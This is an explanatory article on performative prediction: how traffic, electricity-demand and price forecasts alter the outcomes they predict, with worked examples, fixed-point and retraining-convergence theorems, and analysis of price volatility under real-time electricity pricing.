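# Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict in energy and traffic systems

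## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of what it predicts by being made or used. Forecasts of road traffic, electricity demand and electricity prices are often performative, because the drivers, factories and households whose behaviour they describe can read and act on them. The predictor is the person, firm, statistical model or AI system that issues the forecast.

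In July 2011, the authorities in Los Angeles closed ten miles of Interstate 405, one of the busiest freeways in the United States, for a weekend so that contractors could demolish the southern half of a bridge (ACCESS, *Carmageddon in LA*, 2014). Warnings of gridlock, nicknamed "Carmageddon", spread through the city beforehand. But according to the Los Angeles Times article *In ‘Carmageddon,’ some see road map for the future*, streets and freeways were clear, and state figures showed significantly fewer cars on some freeways and lighter traffic even in areas far from the closure. Many drivers had heard the forecast and left their cars at home, and the predicted jam did not form.

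A little over a year later, contractors returned for the northern half of the bridge, and officials again warned of a traffic nightmare. People knew the roads had been empty the first time and might well have ignored the new warning, but they stayed away again, WGBH (2012) reported. CityLab's *Once Again, Carmageddon II Was Practically a Non-Issue* (2012) describes the second weekend as passing without major disruption "despite, or perhaps as a result of" the publicity. CityLab was right to hedge, because nobody observed the same weekends without the warnings, a closed freeway puts some people off driving by itself, and officials had asked residents to stay away as well as telling them what to expect.

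France's traffic information service, Bison Futé, creates a similar loop every year by publishing a calendar that grades each day's expected holiday traffic from green through orange and red to black. The 2026 calendar has six days on which at least one region reaches black, according to The Connexion's *Six ‘black traffic’ days predicted in France for 2026*. Drivers can use such a calendar to pick another day, and road authorities can use the same forecasts to ban lorries and roadworks on the worst dates. Both responses tend to reduce the predicted congestion. *Bison Futé* (2008), a debate summary from the French discussion series Les cafés de la statistique, warns that if the forecast puts drivers off travelling, it will turn out to be false and they will stop believing it. The second Los Angeles weekend is a small piece of evidence that drivers can keep believing forecasts after one fails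 in this way.

### The response function

A response function f gives the outcome that follows when the predictor issues forecast p, or the probability of that outcome. The response is self-defeating if a higher forecast lowers the outcome and self-fulfilling if a higher forecast raises it. The same function can be self-defeating over one range of forecasts and self-fulfilling over another.

A forecast can push people toward the outcome it predicts or away from it, depending on how they respond to what they expect others to do. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) compares a driver choosing between two routes with a depositor at a bank that may be in trouble. The driver takes route A only if she expects fewer than a critical share of the other drivers to take it, which is one half if the roads are equally good. The depositor leaves her money in the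 bank only if she expects enough of the other depositors to leave theirs. A public forecast that most drivers will take route A therefore moves drivers to route B, while a public forecast that most depositors will withdraw leads the rest to withdraw too.

A forecast can also change the outcome when an institution acts on it, even if the people concerned never see the forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. It also describes schools that give extra help to pupils predicted to drop out, which makes them less likely to do so.

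A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. The simplest case is a straight line:

y = a + bp

In the linear model y = a + bp, p is the forecast, y is the outcome, a is the outcome after a forecast of zero, and b is the change in the outcome for each unit added to the forecast. The forecast matches the outcome when p = a + bp, so the fixed point is p = a/(1 − b), provided b is not 1.

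On a hypothetical holiday road, the actual delay is a + bp minutes, where p is the published delay in minutes, a = 180 and b = −0.8. If the forecaster announces no delay, everybody sets out and the delay is 180 minutes. Each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough cars off the road to cut the actual delay by 0.8 minutes. The forecast is correct only at the fixed point, 180/1.8 = 100 minutes, where the actual delay is 180 − 80 = 100 minutes. A forecast of 150 minutes leads to a delay of 180 − 120 = 60 minutes. If the forecaster then announces 60 minutes, the delay is 180 − 48 = 132 minutes. Whether such repeated corrections ever settle depends on the size of b.

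A self-defeating response can therefore have a fixed point, and a forecaster who finds it will be right. The terms used in the literature obscure this. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish predictions that make themselves inaccurate from those "producing self-fulfilling prophecies". On that usage, the 100-minute forecast would count as self-fulfilling, even though raising it shortens the delay. It is safer to keep "self-fulfilling" for responses that slope upward and "fixed point" for the forecast that comes true.

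The slope also determines how visible a mistake is. In the linear case, the outcome differs from the forecast by (1 − b) times the distance between the forecast and the fixed point. On the holiday road, a forecast 50 minutes above the fixed point misses the outcome by 90 minutes. If instead a = 20 and b = 0.8, the response is self-fulfilling and the fixed point is again 100. A forecast of 150 then produces an outcome of 140. The forecaster misses by only 10 despite being 50 above the fixed point, and may well think the forecast was decent.

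### From Morgenstern's objection to a proof

Economists argued about this problem long before anybody forecast traffic by computer. Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, wrote a book on economic forecasting while at Harvard and published it in Austria in 1928. Walter Friedman (2014) describes Morgenstern's two objections in *Fortune Tellers*. The first was that an economy is too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service, a forecasting business, hoped to find in it. The second was that, even if the forecaster had perfect data, any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty, with each man trying to guess what the other will do and knowing that the other is guessing too. He thought the problem gets worse when more than two people are involved.

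Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can still come true when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them quiet. Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

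*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses a drawing to show that at least one possible forecast comes true, even when forecasts change outcomes, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The drawing is a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The outcome equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge shows the outcome for each forecast. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

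The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so if f is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. For several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion requires Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

Morgenstern was right that people react to forecasts but wrong that their reaction must falsify them. On a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, a forecast is correct where the line crosses the diagonal. If the line is continuous and slopes downward throughout, as in the self-defeating case that worried Morgenstern, it crosses exactly once, so there is one correct forecast. A line that slopes upward can cross several times. Any of those forecasts would come true if published, so by publishing one, the forecaster helps choose the outcome.

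The proof doesn't show how to find the crossing point. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own fixed point. If drivers on the holiday road react half as strongly, b is −0.4, and the previously correct forecast of 100 minutes produces a delay of 140 minutes. The fixed point moves to about 129 minutes. To stay accurate, a service like Bison Futé would have to track how much drivers believe its forecasts from year to year.

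A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Jordan (1980) showed this in *On the predictability of economic events*, using a general model of exchange under uncertainty.

### Calibrated forecasts when the response jumps

The continuity requirement excludes some real cases. A heating controller that switches off whenever the forecast price passes a threshold reacts in full or not at all, and so does a school that offers tutoring to every pupil below a cut-off score. In the drawing exercise, this corresponds to lifting the pencil from the paper, so the line can jump over the diagonal without touching it.

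Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can always meet a weaker standard of correctness, calibration, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range. This holds even if the outcome's response to the forecast has jumps. A forecaster is calibrated if, over all the occasions on which she gives a 30% chance, the event happens 30% of the time. Perdomo uses a stricter version, multicalibration, in which the forecasts must also match outcomes within many groups of cases, such as holiday weekends and ordinary Mondays. Formally, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every test function c in a chosen collection, where x is the known features of a case, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. If the collection holds only the constant function 1, the average forecast only has to equal the average outcome.

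The construction needs no prior knowledge of the response function. The predictor repeatedly issues forecasts in live conditions and records how far each one missed. One algorithm that Perdomo uses chooses each new forecast so that the past misses on similar cases with similar forecasts cancel out. If outcomes still exceeded the forecasts near the top of the range, it chooses the top value, and if they still fell below the forecasts near the bottom, it chooses the bottom value. After n rounds, the predictor keeps all n rules it has used and applies one at random to each new case. With suitable algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

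This is a considerable advance on the 1954 result, which was only that a correct forecast exists. But it requires that the forecasts not affect the features x, though they may affect outcomes, and the guarantee for the final rule holds only if people keep responding as they did during the n rounds.

An example from Perdomo shows why the random draw matters. Suppose that an event has probability p + 0.01 after any forecast p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. Every forecast is off by 0.01, so there is no fixed point. But a predictor that chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a value slightly above it is too low half the time and too high the other half, so the errors cancel on average. Any test that varies smoothly with the forecast barely distinguishes the two values, so it detects no error.

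When the forecast causes a bigger jump in demand, errors that cancel on average can still be large each day. For example, heaters might draw 10 megawatts after any demand forecast of up to 7 megawatts, and 4 megawatts after any higher forecast. A predictor that alternates at random between 7 and 7.01 megawatts would be right on average but wrong by about 3 megawatts every day. It would be of little use to a grid operator who has to schedule power stations for tomorrow.

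Perdomo has a different objection to calibrated forecasts, which applies even when the misses are tiny. In the example with the 0.01 misses, the event happens about half the time under the calibrated forecast, and the average squared error is about 0.25, no better than for a guess at a coin toss. If the predictor had announced 0, the event would have had a 1% chance, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. Announcing 1 would have done equally well. The calibrated forecast is therefore about the least accurate one available once its effect on the event is taken into account. Data collected while it is in use can never show this, because no other forecast would fit those data better.

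A forecast that influences an event scores better under squared error if it makes the event nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, whether or not anybody wants the event. A more accurate forecast can therefore lead to a better or a worse outcome. On the holiday road, the accurate forecast of 100 minutes results in a 100-minute delay, while the false forecast of 150 minutes cuts the delay to 60. Officials who cared only about queues would exaggerate the forecast, at least until drivers noticed.

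### Electricity and roads

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When consumption exceeds generation, grid frequency drops, and operators call on reserve plants or, in an emergency, cut customers off. Markets do much of the planning the day before delivery, when generators and retailers bid for each hour or quarter-hour. An auction sets the day-ahead price where supply meets demand, usually at the offer of the most expensive plant needed. Actual consumption never exactly matches the plan, so a real-time price, set close to delivery, settles the difference. Many households pay a flat rate and notice neither price. Price-responsive load is electricity use that shifts or shrinks when the actual or expected price changes, such as a car charger that waits until two in the morning or a factory that stops a furnace for the evening.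 Such load makes price forecasts self-defeating. If the forecast price for six o'clock is high, consumption moves to other hours. The grid then needs fewer expensive plants at six, so the price at six falls, while the hours that receive the extra load become more expensive than expected.

On a road, the equivalent of price is travel time, which rises with the number of cars, slowly while there is room and steeply once the road fills. Planners often use a formula from the old US Bureau of Public Roads, t = t₀(1 + 0.15(v/c)⁴), where t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, v the volume of traffic and c the road's capacity. A drive of 20 minutes on an empty road takes 23 minutes when volume equals capacity and about 35 when it exceeds capacity by half. A prediction that a road will be fast can therefore attract enough cars to make it slow. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert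 when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be quicker, and the crowd takes it and clogs it. If some drivers follow the prediction and others ignore it, the split between the roads changes gradually with the predicted times, and at least one possible prediction will come true. But if every driver takes whichever road has the lower predicted time, even by a few seconds, the whole crowd switches at once, which is the kind of jump that the 1954 proof rules out.

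## When repeated retraining settles down

A forecaster who doesn't know the response function can still learn from each error. The simplest rule is to forecast whatever happened last time. On the holiday road, where a forecast of p minutes produces a delay of 180 − 0.8p minutes, a first forecast of 150 is followed by forecasts of 60, 132 and 74.4. The forecasts alternate above and below the fixed point of 100, and each is 0.8 times as far from it as the one before, so after 18 rounds the error is less than a minute.

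The same rule fails if drivers react more strongly. With a = 225 and b = −1.25, the fixed point is still 100, because 225/2.25 = 100. But if the first forecast is 110, the next three are 87.5, 115.6 and 80.5, and the error grows by a quarter each time. Delays can't fall below zero, so the forecasts would eventually alternate forever between 0 and 225 minutes.

In repeated retraining, the operator applies this rule to a whole statistical model, refitting it each time on data produced while the previous version was in use. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field of the same name, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges.

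### Stable models and optimal models

The framework describes a model by its parameters θ, such as the weights that a traffic model gives to the weather and the day of the week. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that follows when people use model θ. A data point z contains both the features of a case and its outcome, so the framework also covers forecasts that change who travels, and not only how long the trip takes. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

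PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Ordinary machine learning holds the distribution fixed and adjusts only the loss. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged:

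θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

An operator can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use, refitting it and seeing whether the parameters change. Optimality can't be checked this way because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the operator would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that would result from using that model.

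A new model can reduce performative risk by fitting current behaviour better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people toward behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. Retraining only fits the model to current behaviour, so any steering is a side effect.

On the holiday road, the forecast of 100 minutes is both stable and optimal under squared error, because it is exactly right. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when the outcome is partly random. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast and on a feature x, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and x = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.643, which matches the true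 probability. The optimal model predicts 0.75 when the true probability is 0.675. It still has the lower average squared error, 0.225 against 0.230, because its more extreme forecast increases the coin's bias, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Why a weak response lets retraining converge

The convergence theorem uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the distribution of outcomes moves when the model changes by one unit. Formally, W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, where W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
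- Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can tilt the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. The loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl at least as curved as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖². In a sharply curved bowl, a small tilt moves the lowest point only a little.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

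The proof compares the distance between two models before and after retraining. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. At the model that best fits the first set of data, the gradient of the average loss is zero on that data and has size at most βεd on the second set. Because the average loss has curvature of at least γ, the model that best fits the second set is at most βεd/γ away. Retraining therefore turns two models that were d apart into two that are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single model.

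Squared error has β = γ, so for a straight-line response the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. On the original holiday road, each round of retraining multiplies the distance by 0.8, exactly the factor the theorem allows. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that some problems converge no faster than (εβ/γ)ᵗ after t rounds, so nobody can improve the general guarantee for this kind of retraining without further assumptions.

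The theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution after each release. With a finite sample, the guarantee in the 2020 paper requires ε < γ/(2β), and the number of data points needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later result that avoids this exponential growth. If the operator updates the model slightly after every data point and makes the updates smaller over time, the model converges for any ε below γ/β. The operator can also make many updates before each release, which requires fewer releases but more data.

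### What fails at the threshold and above it

At ε = γ/β, the effect of retraining depends on whether the outcome rises or falls as the forecast rises. If a forecast of p always produces an outcome of 1 + p, there is no fixed point, and each round of retraining raises the forecast by 1. If the outcome is 200 − p, the fixed point is 100, but a forecaster who starts at 150 alternates between 150 and 50. When ε is greater than γ/β, a straight-line response has a fixed point, but retraining moves the forecast away from it unless the forecast starts there.

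Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle even when the response is weak, if the loss has the wrong shape. Suppose the loss is βyθ, where y is the outcome and θ lies between −1 and 1. This loss is a straight line in θ instead of a bowl, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If the outcome is εθ, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is. A loss with a kink can also keep retraining from settling, because a tiny change in the data can change its gradient abruptly.

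Retraining can still converge above the threshold, since the theorem covers the worst case. In a simulation with 18,357 loan applicants, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot. The researchers also tested updating the model one small step at a time. None of the sensitivities they tested was low enough for the theorem on small steps to apply, yet the model still converged at the lower ones. The applicants' data were real but their reactions came from a formula, so the simulation checks the mathematics and doesn't estimate how strongly people respond.

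### Smaller steps and older data

The forecaster on the steeper road can restore convergence by moving only part of the way toward each new observation:

new forecast = p + λ(y − p)

In this rule, p is the old forecast, y is the delay that followed and λ is the share of the gap that the forecaster closes. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − λ(1 − b). With b = −1.25 and λ = 0.4, the factor is 1 − 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.1, so a forecast that starts at 110 moves to 101, then 100.1, then 100.01. The fixed point is still 100, but the forecaster no longer overshoots it.

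Damping of this kind can't stabilize a self-fulfilling response steeper than 1. With b = 1.25, the factor is 1 + 0.25λ, which is above 1 for every positive λ, so the forecast still diverges, only more slowly. The theorems can't distinguish this case from a self-defeating response of the same size because ε measures the size of a response but not its direction. A guarantee for ε = 1.25 would have to cover both.

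Including older data in retraining can also reduce the swings. Khorsandi and colleagues study retraining on mixtures of past datasets, each collected under a different version of the model. The table shows results for their simplest mixture, equal parts of the last two datasets, with the straight-line response. Each number is the factor by which the size of the error eventually changes per round when the model is trained with squared-error loss.

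| Rule | b = −1.25 | b = −0.8 | b = 0.8 | b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the latest data | 1.25 (diverges) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 (diverges) |
| Move 40% of the way | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.10 (diverges) |
| Retrain on the last two datasets | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.16 (diverges) |

Both remedies help when the response is self-defeating but delay settling when it is self-fulfilling. Retraining on all past data is an extreme case. Under squared error, the forecast is then the average of every outcome so far. On the steeper road, forecasts starting at 110 settle quickly, moving to 87.5, 101.6 and 100.4. But on the self-fulfilling road with a = 20 and b = 0.8, a forecaster who starts at 150 is still about 11 minutes off after a thousand rounds, while one who uses only the latest data is within a minute after 18. An operator therefore needs to know whether the response is self-defeating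 or self-fulfilling before choosing how much history to keep.

Using older data improves the general guarantees only modestly. In a variant of the framework that measures sensitivity differently, Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on the equivalent of εβ/γ from 1 to about 1.155. In the original framework, they prove that no mixture of past datasets can improve the factor εβ/γ by more than half in the worst case. In that case, the response has many dimensions and each round of retraining reveals only one more, so old data contain nothing about the rest. In their credit-scoring simulation, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the early jumps in loss after each release. Longer histories helped less and less and took more time and memory.

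Another remedy is to add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which increases the loss's curvature γ. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves several results showing that, with suitable regularisation (such as this penalty) or normalisation, even a small stable signal in the data can overcome strong feedback. But a penalty can change where retraining settles. If the forecaster on the steeper road minimises (p − y)² + 0.5p², the forecasts converge to about 82 minutes, while the actual delay is then about 123. Damping would have led to the correct forecast of 100.

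In the straight-line case, the forecaster could use two rounds to calculate the forecast that would come true, instead of retraining repeatedly. On the steeper road, a forecast of 110 minutes gives 87.5 and a forecast of 87.5 gives 115.6. From these the forecaster can work out the slope and announce 100 next. Real outcomes also vary with the weather and much else, so estimating the slope takes many more observations, preferably with forecasts that the operator has varied on purpose.

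### Habits, outside changes and rival predictors

The basic framework assumes that people respond in full to the current model and forget earlier ones. But commuters have habits, and a household may take months to change when it runs the washing machine. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the new model and the current distribution. In one example, people's behaviour is a mixture of responses to past models, with weights that shrink geometrically with each model's age. The paper proves that retraining converges to a matching pair of model and distribution if the transition map is insensitive enough. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) describes each person's state as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends on its current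 state. If the operator held the model fixed, the chain's distribution would settle at D(θ).

Slow responses can make retraining more stable. Suppose drivers on the steeper road make only 40% of their adjustment to a new forecast by the next holiday. The next delay is then 0.6 times the last one plus 0.4 times the delay that would follow a full response. If the forecaster always announces the last delay, the arithmetic is the same as moving the forecast 40% of the way, and the error shrinks tenfold each round. If the forecaster instead waits until drivers have fully adjusted before updating, the forecasts diverge. An operator who tests a forecasting system over a few weeks may therefore see it settle and mistake a slow response for a weak one.

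The response can also change because people stop believing the forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a model by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions lose people's trust and therefore some of their influence. If a traffic forecast is self-defeating, this could make wild swings subside, because drivers would stop following the forecast.

Other things change while the operator retrains, such as fuel prices or the number of electric cars. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) assume that a share of the data comes from a source the forecast can't affect and the rest comes from D(θ). The condition for convergence then loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest value of that share over the period. If 40% of the data on the steeper road came from drivers who never react to the forecast, the effective slope would flatten from −1.25 to −0.75, and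 plain retraining would converge.

The drawback is that the part unaffected by the forecasts may drift, and the stable model drifts with it. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using the stable model at each moment, is at most a multiple of the starting error plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore keeps up with slow seasonal change but performs poorly when conditions change sharply from one round to the next.

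Several predictors may also influence the same people. If two navigation services each retrain on traffic they both influence, each one's forecasts affect the other's data. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, prove that joint retraining converges if α > √(ε₁² + … + εₙ²). Here α is the curvature of the predictors' joint problem, unrelated to Lee and Zrnic's share, and εᵢ measures how sensitive the gradient of predictor i's loss is to changes in all the predictors' choices. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the multi-player conditions reduce to the familiar one when there is a single predictor.

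Two predictors that are each stable alone can be unstable together. If the delay is a − 0.8p₁ − 0.8p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts of two services, either service could retrain and converge while the other kept its forecast fixed. When both retrain at once, their forecasts move together and the combined slope is −1.6, so the swings grow. If the two services instead divided the same drivers between them, each would have a slope of −0.4 and the total would be −0.8, the same as for one service. Stability depends on the total response, so adding a second service can cause instability only if it increases that total.

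Applying any of these conditions requires knowing the constants. Zhong and colleagues object that β usually can't be verified, because that would require knowing how far the data might shift under models nobody has tried. They instead estimate sensitivity from the changes in the loss gradient that occur during retraining, then adjust the loss functions until their condition holds. This is more practical, but the estimate covers only the range of models that operators have used so far. For example, if a grid's customers have barely reacted to small price changes, the estimate could understate their reaction to a large one.

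### Neural networks and responses that jump

Neural networks violate the strong convexity assumption. Their loss has many local minima as a function of the parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. In Khorsandi and colleagues' version of this result, retraining converges if √ε·M/γ < 1, where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction and ε is also measured in terms of predictions. The result still assumes that every round of training finds the best available predictions, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

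Above the threshold, even finding a stable model can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the task is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is barely above 1. PPAD is a class of problems, including many fixed-point problems, that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method of finding it.

A random mixture of models avoids this difficulty. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, start from any learning algorithm with "no regret", one whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The operator keeps every model the algorithm has produced and draws one at random for each use. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture produces. After T rounds, the remaining error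 is at most the total regret divided by T, which for strongly convex losses shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T. Retraining on all past data is one such algorithm. The result holds without a limit on ε, even if the response jumps, and even if the model changes people's features, which Perdomo's calibration result in the previous section did not allow.

Forecasts can settle down even when the outcome doesn't. Suppose the outcome is 1 after any forecast up to ½ and 0 after any higher forecast, much like the concert crowd's sudden switch between roads. If the model is retrained on only the latest data, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it is retrained on all past data, starting from a forecast of 0, its next forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and they approach ½. But the outcome keeps switching between 1 and 0, so the forecasts miss by about half every time.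 No forecast would have a lower squared error, but people would still get stuck on the country road.

### Why a stable model may be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one can't be far apart if the response is weak:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here θ_PO is an optimal model and L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For squared error on a forecast probability, L and γ are both 2, so the limit is 2ε. If ε is 0.05, the stable forecast is within 10 percentage points of the optimal one. If ε is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, so the operator learns nothing from it.

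*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. The outcome z is εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The only stable point is θ = 0, and retraining converges to it whenever ε < γ/β. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², which is highest at θ = 0 when ε > γ/(2β). Retraining therefore leads to the worst model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The loss in this example is artificial, and ordinary forecasting errors may behave better.

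Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on the model with the lowest error. Suppose a bank charges higher interest when it predicts more risk, and the higher rates push up defaults, so that the probability of default is 0.05 + 0.8p after prediction p. This response is weak enough for retraining to converge. Starting from a prediction of 5%, the bank's model moves to 9%, 12.2% and 14.8%, and eventually settles at 25%. Each new model fits the latest data better than the previous one did, and the final model is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.1875. If the bank had predicted no risk for anybody, 5% of customers would have defaulted and the error would have been 0.05.

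The bank could never learn this from its own records, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. It would have to lend to some customers on different terms to discover the alternative.

Miller and colleagues propose finding the optimal model directly by estimating how people respond and then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk. This is much easier when performative risk is itself bowl-shaped, because small improvements then lead to the overall best model. They prove that the risk has this shape if ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the response meets a condition on how it mixes between models. For some simple responses, such as one that shifts every outcome by an amount proportional to θ, the risk can be bowl-shaped however strong the response is.

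A lower performative risk doesn't necessarily mean a better result for the people concerned. If the bank's customers had a baseline risk of 15% instead of 5%, retraining would settle at a default rate of 75%. The performatively optimal prediction, however, would be that every customer is certain to default. Its average squared error would be only 0.05, because 95% of the customers would then default.

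## Electricity prices computed from demand forecasts

Some electricity customers pay a price that the grid operator calculates from a demand forecast, though few customers see the forecast itself. If the forecast is too high, the operator sets the price too high and customers use less than predicted. If the operator then lowers the forecast to match, the price drops and demand rises again. The forecast is self-defeating, as in the holiday road example, because customers' response to the price moves demand away from it. The resulting swings in price and demand can shrink or grow over time.

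Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, work out which of the two happens when customers pay the wholesale price directly. Most US grid operators recalculated that price every five minutes at the time. In the simplest version of the model, each interval has four steps:

1. The operator predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, d(t).
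2. It schedules that much generation at the lowest cost and sets the price at the cost of the last unit. If c(x) is the total cost of generating x units, the price is λ(t+1) = c′(d(t)).
3. Customers use electricity until one more unit is worth no more than the price. If v(x) is the value they get from x units, they choose d(t+1) so that v′(d(t+1)) = λ(t+1).
4. The operator measures d(t+1) and uses it as the next prediction.

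The operator knows c from generators' offers, but it doesn't know v. If it did, it could calculate the price that balances the market in one step. Announcing the price after the interval instead of before it doesn't help if customers expect the next price to equal the last one. The price then follows the same path, and customers, rather than the operator, bear the cost of wrong guesses.

### When the price settles

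Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the price converges if the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity stays below 1 at every price. When the price rises by 1%, demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their use, and supply elasticity is the percentage by which generators increase their output.

In one of their examples, the value of electricity is the square root of the amount used, so customers cut their use by about 2% for each 1% rise in price. Generating an amount x costs x^β in total, which gives a supply elasticity of 1/(β − 1). The ratio is therefore 2(β − 1), and the market is stable if β is below 1.5. The table shows a stable case, β = 1.25, and an unstable one, β = 1.75. Both start at $55, with units chosen so that the market balances at $50.

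| Interval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price if the ratio is 0.5 | $55.0 | $47.7 | $51.2 | $49.4 | $50.3 | $49.9 |
| Price if the ratio is 1.5 | $55.0 | $43.3 | $62.0 | $36.2 | $81.0 | $24.2 |

In both cases, the $55 price cuts demand to 17% below its balanced level. In the stable market, generation costs change little with output, so the operator lowers the price only slightly below $50. In the unstable market, costs rise more steeply with output, and the same drop in demand lowers the price to $43.3. After 25 minutes, the price there is less than half its balanced level. On a logarithmic scale, the response is a straight line whose slope is minus the ratio, so this is the same contraction condition as for repeated retraining.

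A market can be stable even if the ratio is above 1 at some prices. Suppose β is 2 and some customers pay a flat rate and use a fixed amount of electricity whatever the wholesale price. The ratio for the remaining customers is 2, so a market with only those customers would be unstable. But the fixed load makes total demand less responsive to price, and a market that starts near the balanced price settles if fixed load makes up more than half of demand. Roozbehani and colleagues prove stability in such cases with a more general definition of elasticity. They conclude that real-time pricing for a small part of the population shouldn't destabilize a grid, and that the danger comes when most customers pay real-time prices.

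Even a stable market can be volatile. If random disturbances keep changing demand, the guaranteed limit on the average swing in supply is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. In a simulated day with fixed load at 7.5% of its usual level, prices were 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In a second simulated market, with different costs and 70% of the fixed load remaining, demand was 2.3 times as volatile.

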